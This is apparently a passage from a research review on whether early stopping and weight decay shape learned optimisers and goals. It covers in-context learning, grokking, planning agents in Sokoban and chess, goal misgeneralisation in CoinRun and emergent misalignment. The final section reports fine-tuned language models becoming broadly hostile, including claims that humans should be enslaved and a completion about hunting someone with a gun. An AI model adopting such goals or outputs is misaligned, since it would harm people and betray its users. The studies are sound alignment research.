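In at least one kind of task, the general procedure may itself be a form of optimisation. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences that simple dynamical systems had generated. They suspected that the network fits a small linear model to the sequence so far, using gradient descent, and then predicts with that model. The loss that this inner procedure reduces is

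L(Φ) = ½ Σ (next item − Φ × item)²

where Φ is the inner model's parameter and the sum runs over the pairs of neighbouring items seen so far.

Take the sequence 8, 4, 2. It contains two examples of the rule, 8 → 4 and 4 → 2. If Φ starts at 0, the gradient is −(8 × 4 + 4 × 2) = −40, and one step with a learning rate of 0.01 moves Φ to 0.4. The prediction for the item after 2 is then 0.8, when the right answer is 1. The same prediction can be written as

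0.01 × [4 × (8 × 2) + 2 × (4 × 2)] = 0.8

Here each earlier outcome (4, then 2) is weighted by how well the item before it matches the current item. Attention layers, which let each position in a transformer's input collect information from earlier positions, compute such weighted sums. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that one simplified attention layer can carry out exactly one such gradient step. In a second construction, several layers first rescale the inputs, so one step comes close to the best fit. In the example, dividing by 8² + 4² = 80 instead of multiplying by 0.01 gives Φ = 0.5 and the correct prediction.

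The proofs show only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training produces something similar, the researchers checked whether each position held both its own item and the one before it, as the constructions require. The networks received only one item per position, so the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple decoders, to recover past items from the first layer's output. In a transformer with seven attention layers, the probe at position 50 could recover item 49 almost perfectly, but its error rose quickly for older items. When they hid part of the system's state, so that good predictions required a longer history, the probe could recover items as far back as item 46.

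A probe can show that information is present but not that later layers use it. Von Oswald and colleagues also designed an attention layer that solves the whole fitting problem at once. A two-layer network containing this layer stored past items much as the deeper standard network did. They conclude that training on prediction alone produced a gradient-based learning procedure spread over several layers.

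They call this procedure a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser. It does adjust a candidate solution to improve a score, and nobody programmed it to. But it chooses the parameters of a predictive model, not actions for their effects on the world, and it starts afresh with each sequence. Its objective is prediction error, which the outer training also minimises, so there is no mismatch between the two that could produce a mistaken goal. The network may not even represent an objective, since the weighted sum gives the result of a gradient step without calculating the loss. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can produce an inner learning procedure, but very weak evidence about systems with goals of their own.

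### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied how very long training affects in-context learning. They trained a 12-layer transformer on images of handwritten characters from 1,600 classes, with 20 images per class. Every training sequence contained eight labelled images, followed by a ninth for the network to label. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the ninth, so the network could find the matching images and copy their label. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels and ignore the eight images.

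The researchers tested the two strategies separately. To test in-context learning, they randomly labelled one of two classes 0 and the other 1 in each sequence, so memorised labels were useless and guessing would be right half the time. To test in-weights learning, they gave the network eight labelled images unrelated to the ninth, so it could answer only by using memorised labels.

An earlier experiment with this set-up, led by Stephanie Chan in 2022, stopped after 500,000 training steps, when in-context learning was still improving. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps. Training loss fell throughout, but in-context learning peaked and then gradually disappeared, while in-weights learning slowly improved.

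Standard early stopping, which monitors held-out loss, would not have detected the decline in in-context learning. There were more than 10²⁷ possible training sequences, so the network almost never saw the same one twice, and held-out sequences built from the same images would have been no harder for it than the training sequences. Held-out loss should therefore have kept falling with training loss. An engineer would have had to monitor the test with random labels to stop while in-context learning was still strong.

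The fading was hard to prevent by changing the model or the data. Adding layers had no consistent effect. More classes or a wider network made in-context learning peak higher and decline more slowly. More images per class also raised the peak but made the decline faster. When a few classes were common and most were rare, as with words in natural language, in-context learning appeared much later and then declined slowly, but with a very uneven distribution it never appeared. Singh and colleagues also replaced the images with word-piece representations from the Llama language models. In-context learning didn't always emerge with these, but wherever it did, it later faded.

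L2 regularisation was the most effective remedy for the fading. As the researchers strengthened the penalty, the fading slowed and then stopped, at least for as long as they trained. At strengths above 0.0001 it returned, and the network didn't learn to answer from memory either. The researchers also applied the penalty to one part of the network at a time, which gave a clue to how it worked. Penalising only the attention layers didn't prevent the fading, but penalising only the MLP layers, which process each position separately and which other research has linked to stored facts, reduced it. Penalising only the part of the network that encodes the images also reduced it.

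In this set-up, stopping early and moderate weight decay both preserve the adaptive algorithm, while long training without a penalty removes it. This is evidence against the hope that the two methods would leave a network with only stored answers. The result is roughly what would be expected from the compression argument, since one matching procedure works for all 1,600 classes, while memorisation requires storing something for each. Singh and colleagues infer that the in-context solution has a smaller weight norm.

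Early stopping and regularisation produce different networks, however. When the regularisation penalty was strong enough to keep in-context learning, the network learned little or nothing in its weights. Large language models do both kinds of learning, and the only way Singh and colleagues found to keep both in their small networks was to stop training at the right time.

### Why the stored answers win

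Singh and colleagues suggest that networks abandon in-context learning, even though it already solves the task, because it competes with in-weights learning for space in the network's internal representation. In-context learning lasted longer in wider networks, which have more space. To check whether width just made in-context learning easier, the researchers trained networks on tasks that only one of the two strategies could solve. Width consistently helped in-weights learning but not in-context learning, which supports the competition explanation.

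Competition doesn't explain which strategy wins. Singh and colleagues propose that attention is never perfectly selective, so a little weight always goes to images that don't match. If this limits the network to a probability of 0.99 on the correct label, its loss is about 0.01. A memorised answer can reach 0.999, with a loss of about 0.001. Training favours the memorised answer because its loss is lower, even though both answers are right. They left this idea for later work to test.

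*Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns a similar idea into a mathematical model. The model has one predictor that memorises labels and one that copies them from the context, and it uses whichever is expected to do better on the input. When the context contains irrelevant labels, the copying predictor's error cannot fall below a certain level. With ten possible labels and eight examples in the context, one of them irrelevant, the minimum loss is about 0.028 for one choice of settings. The memorising predictor improves with every example of the same input. If the label is always the same, a standard estimator gives it a probability of (N + ½)/(N + 5) after N examples, so the loss is 0.36 after ten examples, 0.044 after 100 and 0.0045 after 1,000. It falls below the copying predictor's minimum after about 160 examples.

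This explains why rare classes help in-context learning to last, since the network takes longer to collect enough examples of each, and why more training eventually undermines it, as rare classes become familiar. The model doesn't fully account for the results of Singh and colleagues, because their task allows both strategies to succeed. In tasks of that kind, Chan and colleagues sometimes found that in-context learning persisted or that the two strategies coexisted, so fading isn't inevitable. They also found that fine-tuning a language model, Gemini Nano 1, to memorise certain data could reduce its ability to learn from context.

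Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, observed competition between two algorithms inside the network. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. A network could estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence itself, which works for any chain. Or it could identify which training chain had produced the sequence and recall that chain's probabilities, which requires less evidence but fails on new chains.

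With fewer than about 94 training chains, the network memorised them and never learned the general method based on transitions. With more, it learned the general method, but later switched to memorisation if there were fewer than about 7,000. The time before the switch grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. By this formula, the general method lasts four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000. The 7,000 limit is an estimate from this trend, because no experiment can run long enough to show that the network never switches.

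The lower limit depended on which circuit (a set of connected parts that carry out a computation) developed faster. When the researchers slowed the learning of the general circuit without changing what the network could represent, the limit roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of each chain, the limit rose tenfold. Final performance alone therefore did not determine which circuit the network developed. Anything that changes the relative speed at which two circuits develop, including regularisation, could change the outcome.

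Gibson and colleagues suggest that the loss of the general method is a form of overfitting. It is unusual because the network also does better on new sequences from the chains it has memorised. Performance on held-out sequences from those chains would improve steadily, and the overfitting would show up only on sequences from new chains.

### Grokking and the cost of a circuit

Singh and colleagues describe the fading of in-context learning as in a sense the opposite of grokking, where a network memorises first and finds the general rule much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named this delayed generalisation in *Grokking*, after training small transformers on tables of modular arithmetic. In their best-known example, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 fitted those entries almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps, but took nearly a million to do as well on the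 rest.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. Their one-layer transformer added numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. It represented the numbers as angles and combined them using trigonometric identities. This general circuit grew gradually while performance on held-out examples was still poor. Performance improved suddenly later, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. A checkpoint that fails on held-out examples can therefore already contain much of a general algorithm.

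*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes why weight decay favours the general circuit. A network can lower its training loss by giving correct answers with more confidence, but this takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. If two circuits can produce the same output, training with weight decay shifts towards the one that does so with the smaller weight norm, which the paper calls more efficient. Memorisation becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because each additional example requires more weight norm, while a general rule requires about the same amount regardless of the number of examples.

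Suppose that memorising requires one unit of squared weight norm per example and the general rule requires 300 units in total. With 100 examples, memorising requires 100 units and so incurs the smaller penalty. With 1,000 examples it requires 1,000 units, so the general rule incurs the smaller penalty. Doubling the strength of the penalty doubles it for both circuits and leaves the crossover at 300 examples. In this simple picture, the amount of data determines which circuit prevails, and the strength of the decay mainly affects how quickly that happens.

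Varma and colleagues predicted from the theory that a network that had already learned the general rule would return to memorising if they continued training it on a small enough part of the data. Their experiments confirmed this. Because the result is so odd, the correct prediction is a reason for some confidence in the theory, at least for modular arithmetic.

Grokking is therefore an exception to D'Angelo and colleagues' claim that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser. Nanda and colleagues' network had no normalisation layers, so it couldn't reduce the penalty just by rescaling its weights.

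Early stopping based on held-out loss may well end training before the general circuit becomes dominant. In Power and colleagues' example, a patience of 10,000 steps would probably have ended the run with the memorised solution. The outcome depends on the order in which algorithms form. Early stopping preserves in-context learning in Singh and colleagues' networks, where the adaptive algorithm forms first, but misses the general rule in grokking, where memorisation comes first. A moderate weight penalty favoured the general algorithm in both cases. The similarity that theorists proved between early stopping and an L2 penalty in linear models therefore doesn't reliably predict which algorithm survives in these networks.

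### When decay acts

If algorithms compete during training, the timing of a penalty could matter as well as its strength. Sarwan Ali (2026) tested this with a two-layer transformer in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*. Each input contained one of 16 keys and two symbols from a set of eight. Each symbol stood for a fixed reshuffling of the keys, and the network had to apply the two reshufflings in order. It was trained on 45 of the 64 pairs of symbols and tested on the other 19. A network that had memorised the answers for each training pair would fail the test, while one that had learned what each symbol did could work out the new pairs.

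Most runs lasted 20,000 steps. Accuracy on the new pairs was 0.151 without weight decay and 0.912 with decay throughout training. Decay only from step 5,000 to step 10,000 did as well, at 0.931, but decay only in the first 5,000 steps left accuracy at 0.151. Ali used stronger decay in the short windows, so that its strength times the number of steps was the same as in the run with decay throughout.

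The next table compares windows with this same total, averaged over three runs each.

| Position of window | 2,000 steps at strength 0.01 | 5,000 steps at strength 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.103 | 0.151 |
| Middle | 0.847 | 0.908 |
| Late | 0.503 | 0.735 |

In these runs, the total amount of weight decay was a poor guide to its effect. Applying it in a late window was less effective than in a middle one but much more effective than in an early one, so weight decay could still change the outcome after the network had trained for 15,000 steps without it.

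Ali explains the results with a simplified model in which memorisation develops quickly and the shared rule slowly. Decay at the start makes no difference because it shrinks both equally, but decay after memorisation has finished mostly weakens the memorised answers, which lets the rule develop. If this model is right, decay should begin to matter after 200 to 500 steps and stop mattering at about 12,000 to 15,000.

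The measurements don't fit this explanation very well. The failed window from step 0 to step 5,000 covers more than 4,000 steps of the period in which decay should work, and the late window starts when that period should be over. Moving the early window 100 steps later raised average accuracy from 0.151 to 0.607, and moving it 400 steps later raised it to 0.928. These windows overlap almost completely, so if decay in the first few hundred steps had no effect, the window starting at step 0 should have worked nearly as well. It seems more likely that very early decay does harm. But under the update rule Ali gives, the first 100 steps of decay shrink the weights by only about 0.12 per cent. Such a large effect from such a small change needs to be repeated independently before anyone relies on it.

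Ali's other experiments show how narrow the finding is. Decay throughout training gave 0.912 in one set of runs and 0.77 in another. In a four-layer network it gave only 0.15, while middle windows averaged about 0.50, with large differences between runs. In a grokking task, the advantage of a window disappeared: constant decay produced the general rule after about 700 steps, while decay limited to the middle part of training took about 3,500. On SCAN, a harder language-like task, no schedule produced a single fully correct test answer; timing can influence which solution a network learns only if the network can reach both.

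### How much decay

Strong weight decay can prevent a general algorithm from forming even when moderate decay helps it form. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a one-layer transformer that learned facts about two groups of invented entities, with the relations in one group exactly mirroring those in the other. The researchers tested whether the network could chain two known relations together, and whether it could identify an entity's counterpart in the other group when training had never paired the two. They call the second ability analogical reasoning.

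The network first memorised the facts, then learned to chain relations, and finally learned to draw analogies. With weight decay of 0.01 or 0.1, it learned analogies sooner than with no decay. With weight decay of 1.0, it could still chain relations but never learned analogies. A strong penalty can therefore prevent one general ability from developing while sparing another. Stopping training after the network had learned to chain relations, but before it had learned analogies, would have had a similar result.

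Analogical reasoning sometimes faded too. In one setting with 1,000 kinds of relation, the network learned it and then gradually lost it as the internal representations of matching entities moved out of alignment. Networks of width 128 and 256 were more likely to learn analogies than those of width 64 or 512, so it is hard to predict what would happen at much larger scales.

The results vary with the amount of regularisation in the same way across three tasks. Ali's figures in the table are averages over eight runs with constant decay.

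| Study and ability | No penalty | Moderate penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues: learning labels from context | Appears, then fades | Persists | Fades again above 0.0001 |
| Ali: combining symbols in new pairs | 0.137 | 0.925 at 0.001 | 0.105 at 0.01 |
| Minegishi and colleagues: drawing analogies | Appears late | Appears sooner at 0.01 and 0.1 | Never appears at 1.0 |

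The coefficients aren't comparable between rows, because Singh and colleagues use an L2 penalty with Adam, which isn't equivalent to Ali's weight decay. The useful range also shifts within a single task. In Ali's experiments, a strength of 0.003 applied throughout training gave an accuracy of only 0.281, but 0.004 worked well when applied only for a window of 5,000 steps. Developers can't take a safe or effective strength from one of these studies and apply it elsewhere.

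Engineers usually choose a strength of weight decay that gives good performance on new examples. In all three tasks, this would favour a general algorithm over stored answers. A penalty strong enough to suppress the general algorithm would also remove the ability it provides. If a learned search procedure behaved in the same way, no setting of weight decay would keep its benefits and remove its risks.

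### What small networks leave open

Singh and colleagues ran each setting with only two random seeds, and most of the other experiments used three. So few repetitions can show a large effect, such as in-context learning disappearing in every run, but they cannot locate a threshold precisely. The networks were also tiny by current standards, and all the tasks were artificial.

Language differs from the tasks in these experiments in ways that could change the outcome. It contains a huge number of rare words and topics, and rare items in the training data delayed the fading of in-context learning in Singh and colleagues' networks. They suggest that this may be why nobody had reported such fading in large language models, and warn that it could still happen if developers trained small models for much longer. Minegishi and colleagues examined two versions of Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion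 parameters, and found that matching entities came into alignment there too, though here it happened from layer to layer as the model processed a prompt. This suggests that small and large networks may use similar mechanisms for analogy, but they didn't test how early stopping or weight decay affects the larger ones.

The researchers also knew in advance which algorithms to look for. Singh and colleagues could detect in-context learning by shuffling the labels because they had designed a task in which shuffling would distinguish it from memorisation. Researchers don't have comparable tests for every kind of search or planning that a large network might learn. Networks that match images, estimate probabilities or do modular addition also have no preferences about what happens outside their input, so experiments on mistaken goals need systems that act.

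## Experiments on game-playing agents: planning and mistaken goals

Researchers can design game levels that reveal whether an agent plans ahead or which goal it pursues. Much of the work on planning uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong move can make a level impossible to finish.

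### An agent that benefits from time to think

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, which rewards successful play without giving the agent a simulator of the game or a planning algorithm. Their best all-round network has three layers, each with a grid-shaped memory that matches the board. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, reusing the same weights. Hubinger and colleagues expected this kind of design to favour learned optimisers.

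After a billion steps of play on 900,000 levels, this network solved 99 per cent of new levels. An agent with a built-in procedure for imagining future moves solved 84 per cent. To test for planning, the researchers made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board didn't change, but the network kept running, and its success on harder levels rose by about 5 per cent. A simpler recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory did not improve with the extra time, and a table of stored moves wouldn't either.

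Guez and colleagues also trained a smaller version, with one layer that runs once per move. When both networks were trained on only 10,000 levels, the gap between success on those levels and on new ones was 6.5 percentage points for the larger network and 33.5 for the smaller. The larger network has about a sixth more weights but does roughly three times as much computation per move. It may overfit less because it can compute more of its answers during play. Shrinking a network to prevent overfitting can therefore increase it, at least in a game where more computation during play helps.

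### Reading the plan and changing it

An agent that benefits from extra time gives only indirect evidence of planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself in an agent of the same design. For each square of the board, they trained a linear probe to predict from the network's memory whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. They scored the probes by F1, which is 1 for perfect predictions and falls with false alarms and missed cases. F1 was between 0.91 and 0.93 for all four directions when the probes used the second layer's memory. A probe given only the board scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth, so the information came from the network's own processing.

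The researchers then changed the agent's plan by adding the probe's patterns to the network's memory. They used 200 handmade levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The added patterns marked the short route as unused and pointed the agent or the box towards the long one. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route, with random patterns of similar size for comparison.

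| Change to the plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe's pattern | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random pattern | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe's pattern | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random pattern | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The results varied widely between random patterns, but the probe's patterns clearly did better, most of all in the third layer. So the network uses this information to choose its moves.

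Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a stricter test on their own copy of the agent, using difficult standard levels. Their probe for box directions had an F1 of 0.864. When they changed the planned direction of a box, the agent's action changed to match in 49.3 per cent of cases on average, or 82.5 per cent if they counted a case as a success when any of the alternative directions worked without trapping the box. Changing the agent's own planned path worked in only 7.1 per cent of cases, far less often than in Bush and colleagues' handmade levels. A likely reason is that the agent's path matters only when it isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves that push boxes.

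The agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually at the start of a level, although it lost 0.1 points with every step. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and about three quarters of the early ones disappeared when the researchers gave the agent six steps of computation without penalty. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that penalising running time would discourage search. Here the penalty per move was small compared with the reward of 10 for finishing a level, and the agent still took extra moves that gave it more time to compute.

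In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how the network builds its plans. They found parts of its memory, which they call path channels, that each represent movement in a particular direction. The network starts paths at the boxes and at the targets and extends them square by square until they meet. Where a path runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can take over. When paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers found the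 same kind of mechanism in four other networks trained from different random starts.

Whether this makes the agent a learned optimiser depends on how strictly one reads the definition, which requires a search guided by an internal objective. Bush and colleagues describe the process as a search that evaluates plans, because the agent drops routes that can't work and reassigns boxes that compete for the same target. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. They looked for a score for each plan inside the network and found none. The evidence for planning is strong, but nobody has located a separate objective that guides it.

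The agent's behaviour in unusual levels gives some idea of what that objective would be. When Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the board, so that its actions had no effect, the network still drew routes from boxes to targets. It also drew them in levels with five or six boxes, though it had trained only on levels with four. The designers wanted the agent to connect boxes to targets, so this is a case of learned planning without a mistaken goal.

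### When planning appeared, and under what limits

Planning appeared early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million steps over the first 50 million of a 250-million-step run. The network's representation of future moves largely formed in that period, and checkpoints with a better representation gained more from time to think, measured by the number of additional levels they solved. In the 2024 experiments, which ran for about 2 billion steps, most of the benefit from thinking time appeared within the first 70 million, or 3.5 per cent of the run. After about 200 million steps, the benefit stopped growing on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. The researchers speculate that the agent had become better at deciding for itself when to stop and think, so the extra time helped it less.

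A patience rule would have ended training much too late to prevent this. The table shows the percentage of new levels that the 2024 agent solved as training went on.

| Training steps | Ordinary levels | Medium levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4 | 47.9 |
| 500 million | 97.9 | 66.6 |
| 1 billion | 99.2 | 70.4 |
| 2 billion | 99.3 | 76.6 |

The agent's success rate on medium levels was still rising at the end of training, long after it had begun to plan. To get an agent that didn't plan, an engineer would have had to stop training in the first few per cent of the run, and the agent would have been much less skilled. In Guez and colleagues' experiments, the agent solved about 80 per cent of ordinary levels after 20 million steps, and it might already have been planning to some extent by then.

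Each of these agents trained for a fixed number of steps, and its learning rate fell to zero, or to a hundredth of its initial value, by a set point, regardless of held-out performance. All three groups also used an entropy bonus of 0.01, which rewards an agent for choosing actions somewhat randomly. This bonus resembles a KL penalty with a uniformly random policy as the reference.

The L2 penalties were very light and applied only near the output. Guez and colleagues and Bush and colleagues both used a coefficient of 0.001 for the raw action scores and 0.00001 for the weights of the final layers that produce those scores and estimate future reward. The 2024 agent's coefficients were 640 times smaller, but only because its training averaged the loss over steps instead of summing it. Taufeeque and colleagues believed the penalty had "essentially no effect" and kept it to match the original.

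The plan is in the recurrent layers, which had no L2 penalty. These experiments show that planning can form under an entropy bonus, a fixed budget and a slight L2 penalty on the output, but not that it would survive weight decay on the layers that contain it. The papers compare different architectures, data and amounts of training, but they include no matching run without the entropy bonus or the L2 penalty, so they don't show whether either made planning more or less likely.

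The agent in the 2025 paper had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and its plans became unstable over long distances. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level. Weight decay shrinks weights, so applying it to these might shorten the plans that the network can sustain. But training could compensate by making other weights larger, and none of these experiments tested the effect of weight decay on plan length.

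### Look-ahead within a single pass

The Sokoban agent can loop, so it can refine a plan over many steps. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a chess network that has no such loop. The network is part of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines it with a hand-written search. The researchers studied the network without the search. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that takes one position as input and picks a move in one pass.

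The researchers began with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied Leela's internal activity for one square from the changed position into a run on the original position. If Leela's answer got worse, it had been using information stored on that square.

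The test used sequences in which Leela moves, the opponent replies, and Leela moves again. Disturbing the tenth layer at the square where Leela's second move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most important other square in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to about 37 per cent. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe predicted Leela's second move with 92 per cent accuracy.

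Part of the mechanism was concentrated in one attention head in the twelfth layer, which often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that one connection to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections all at once had a much smaller effect.

Jenner and colleagues also found 78 attention heads that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook, spread fairly evenly across the layers. Leela seems to have learned many copies of the same step, which a network without a loop needs in order to repeat it. Having to learn each copy separately may limit how far a network can look ahead, but it didn't prevent Leela from learning to look ahead.

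Later work supports the finding and complicates it. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the original tests on "forgotten" puzzles and finds that the look-ahead works normally there, but learned priors override it. A network can therefore contain a working look-ahead procedure without acting on its result, so a test of behaviour alone could miss it.

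The original puzzles were a small sample deliberately chosen to be favourable, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where the first move and the reply landed on different squares. These results don't show that Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also come from a finished network, so we can't learn from them when in training look-ahead formed or whether any penalty encouraged it.

### Running past the coin

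CoinRun, a simple platform game, gives the clearest example of an agent that learns the wrong goal. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the experiments of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

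Many of the trained agents avoided the obstacles, missed the coin and went on to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation. As with the red doors, testing on new levels of the original kind couldn't have revealed it. The standard agent in *CoinRun* (2023) trained on 100,000 different levels for 200 million steps and still learned the wrong goal, because the coin was at the right-hand end of every level.

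Changing the levels did help. In the 2021 experiments, agents ran past the coin less often when it had been placed randomly in a larger share of their training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the basic result and then varied the range of positions instead. When the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of a training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. Even with this modest variation, running to the end is no longer equivalent to collecting the coin. In the 2023 experiments, a different kind of agent kept learning on levels where the coin had been moved, and it learned to go for the coin even though it received no reward on those levels.

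### What limits on training might do to the goal

These results come from changing the levels rather than the penalties or the length of training. The Sokoban researchers tracked planning across checkpoints but didn't measure how the agent's goal changed. We can't tell from either set of results whether weight decay, an entropy bonus or a shorter run would make an agent more likely to pursue the coin.

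The theory for linear models suggests that the answer depends on whether training contains any levels that separate the two goals. Suppose the coin is in a random place in one level in 50, and that a single feature represents the difference between "coin" and "end of the level". The feature has size one in those levels and zero in the others, so its curvature is 0.02. With the same settings as before, 100 steps of training at a learning rate of 0.1 give the feature 18 per cent of its full weight, and 1,000 steps give it 86 per cent. An L2 penalty of 0.1 leaves it with 17 per cent, and a penalty of 0.01 with 67 per cent. Less training or a stronger penalty would favour running to the end, because the evidence for the intended goal is rare.

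If the coin is always at the end of the level, the curvature is zero and the agent can't learn to distinguish the coin from the end, however long it trains. An entropy bonus makes the agent try more varied actions, but it can't produce a level with the coin somewhere else. Real agents are not linear models, so these figures only show which way the effect could go.

An experiment on training length would also have to separate an agent's goal from its skill. Suppose an agent at an early checkpoint dies or gets stuck in 60 per cent of the test levels and runs past the coin in three quarters of the rest, which is 30 per cent of all levels. At a later checkpoint it dies or gets stuck in only 10 per cent of levels and still runs past the coin in three quarters of the rest, which is 67.5 per cent of all levels. The agent has the same preference at both checkpoints, but at the early one it is worse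 at reaching the end of the level. If the experiment only counted the share of all levels in which the agent pursued the wrong goal, early stopping would seem to have more than halved it.

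## Fine-tuning experiments: preventing misaligned behaviour in language models

Researchers fine-tune a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, vary how long it trains or how tightly its training is constrained, and then measure how it behaves on subjects the examples don't cover. These experiments come closer to testing early stopping and regularisation directly than the game experiments, none of which varied training length or penalty strength while measuring the agent's goal.

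### Broad harm from narrow examples

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe emergent misalignment, their name for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. They first reported the effect in 2025. Language models that they fine-tuned to write insecure code began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to code, for example by claiming that humans should be enslaved.

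Each training example is a request for help with a Python program, followed by an answer with a security hole. None of the examples contain threats, and the researchers removed comments and variable names that referred to security. Held-out examples from the same dataset would also be insecure programs, so, as with the red doors, testing on them can't distinguish a model that only writes insecure code from one that has also become hostile in general.

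### Stopping before the misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested whether a shorter training run would teach a model to write insecure code without making it hostile. They used GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model for one pass through 5,400 examples of insecure code, which took about 40 steps, and saved checkpoints of the open models at regular intervals. As a control, they trained a second copy of each model on secure code, because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less aligned. They trained all the open models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

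The original studies used eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate of misaligned answers was 6 per cent, compared with 20 per cent on the original eight. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore wrote a larger test of 240 unfinished sentences about subjects such as deception, violence and power. Each model completed every sentence three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. When completing "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun, while the copy trained on secure code described ending the friendship.

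The researchers counted a model as misaligned if its average score was significantly lower than that of its secure-code copy. GPT-4o was misaligned by this measure. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were misaligned with both of the random seeds tested, and three others were misaligned with one seed, for a total of seven misaligned runs. For each of these runs, the researchers found the latest checkpoint whose score did not differ significantly from the secure copy's.

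| Model and seed | Coding task learned at the latest passing checkpoint (%) | Step of that checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 75.1 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 87.2 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 93.3 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 96.6 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 98.5 | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 100 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 100 | 8 |

In five of the seven runs, the model had learned at least 90 per cent of the task by this point, and the average over all seven was 93 per cent. How much of the task a model lost by stopping was hard to predict, even for a single model. Qwen3-235B lost about 3 per cent with one seed and a quarter with the other.

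These stopping points were chosen using an alignment test, not held-out loss. Loss on held-out insecure code measures how well a model writes insecure code. In the second Qwen3-235B run, the model had yet to learn a quarter of that skill at step 12, so held-out loss would presumably have kept falling while the model became misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned almost all of the skill by step 8, and a patience rule might have ended its run soon afterwards, but only because the task was easy for it. To use early stopping in this way, developers need a test for the unwanted behaviour before they start training.

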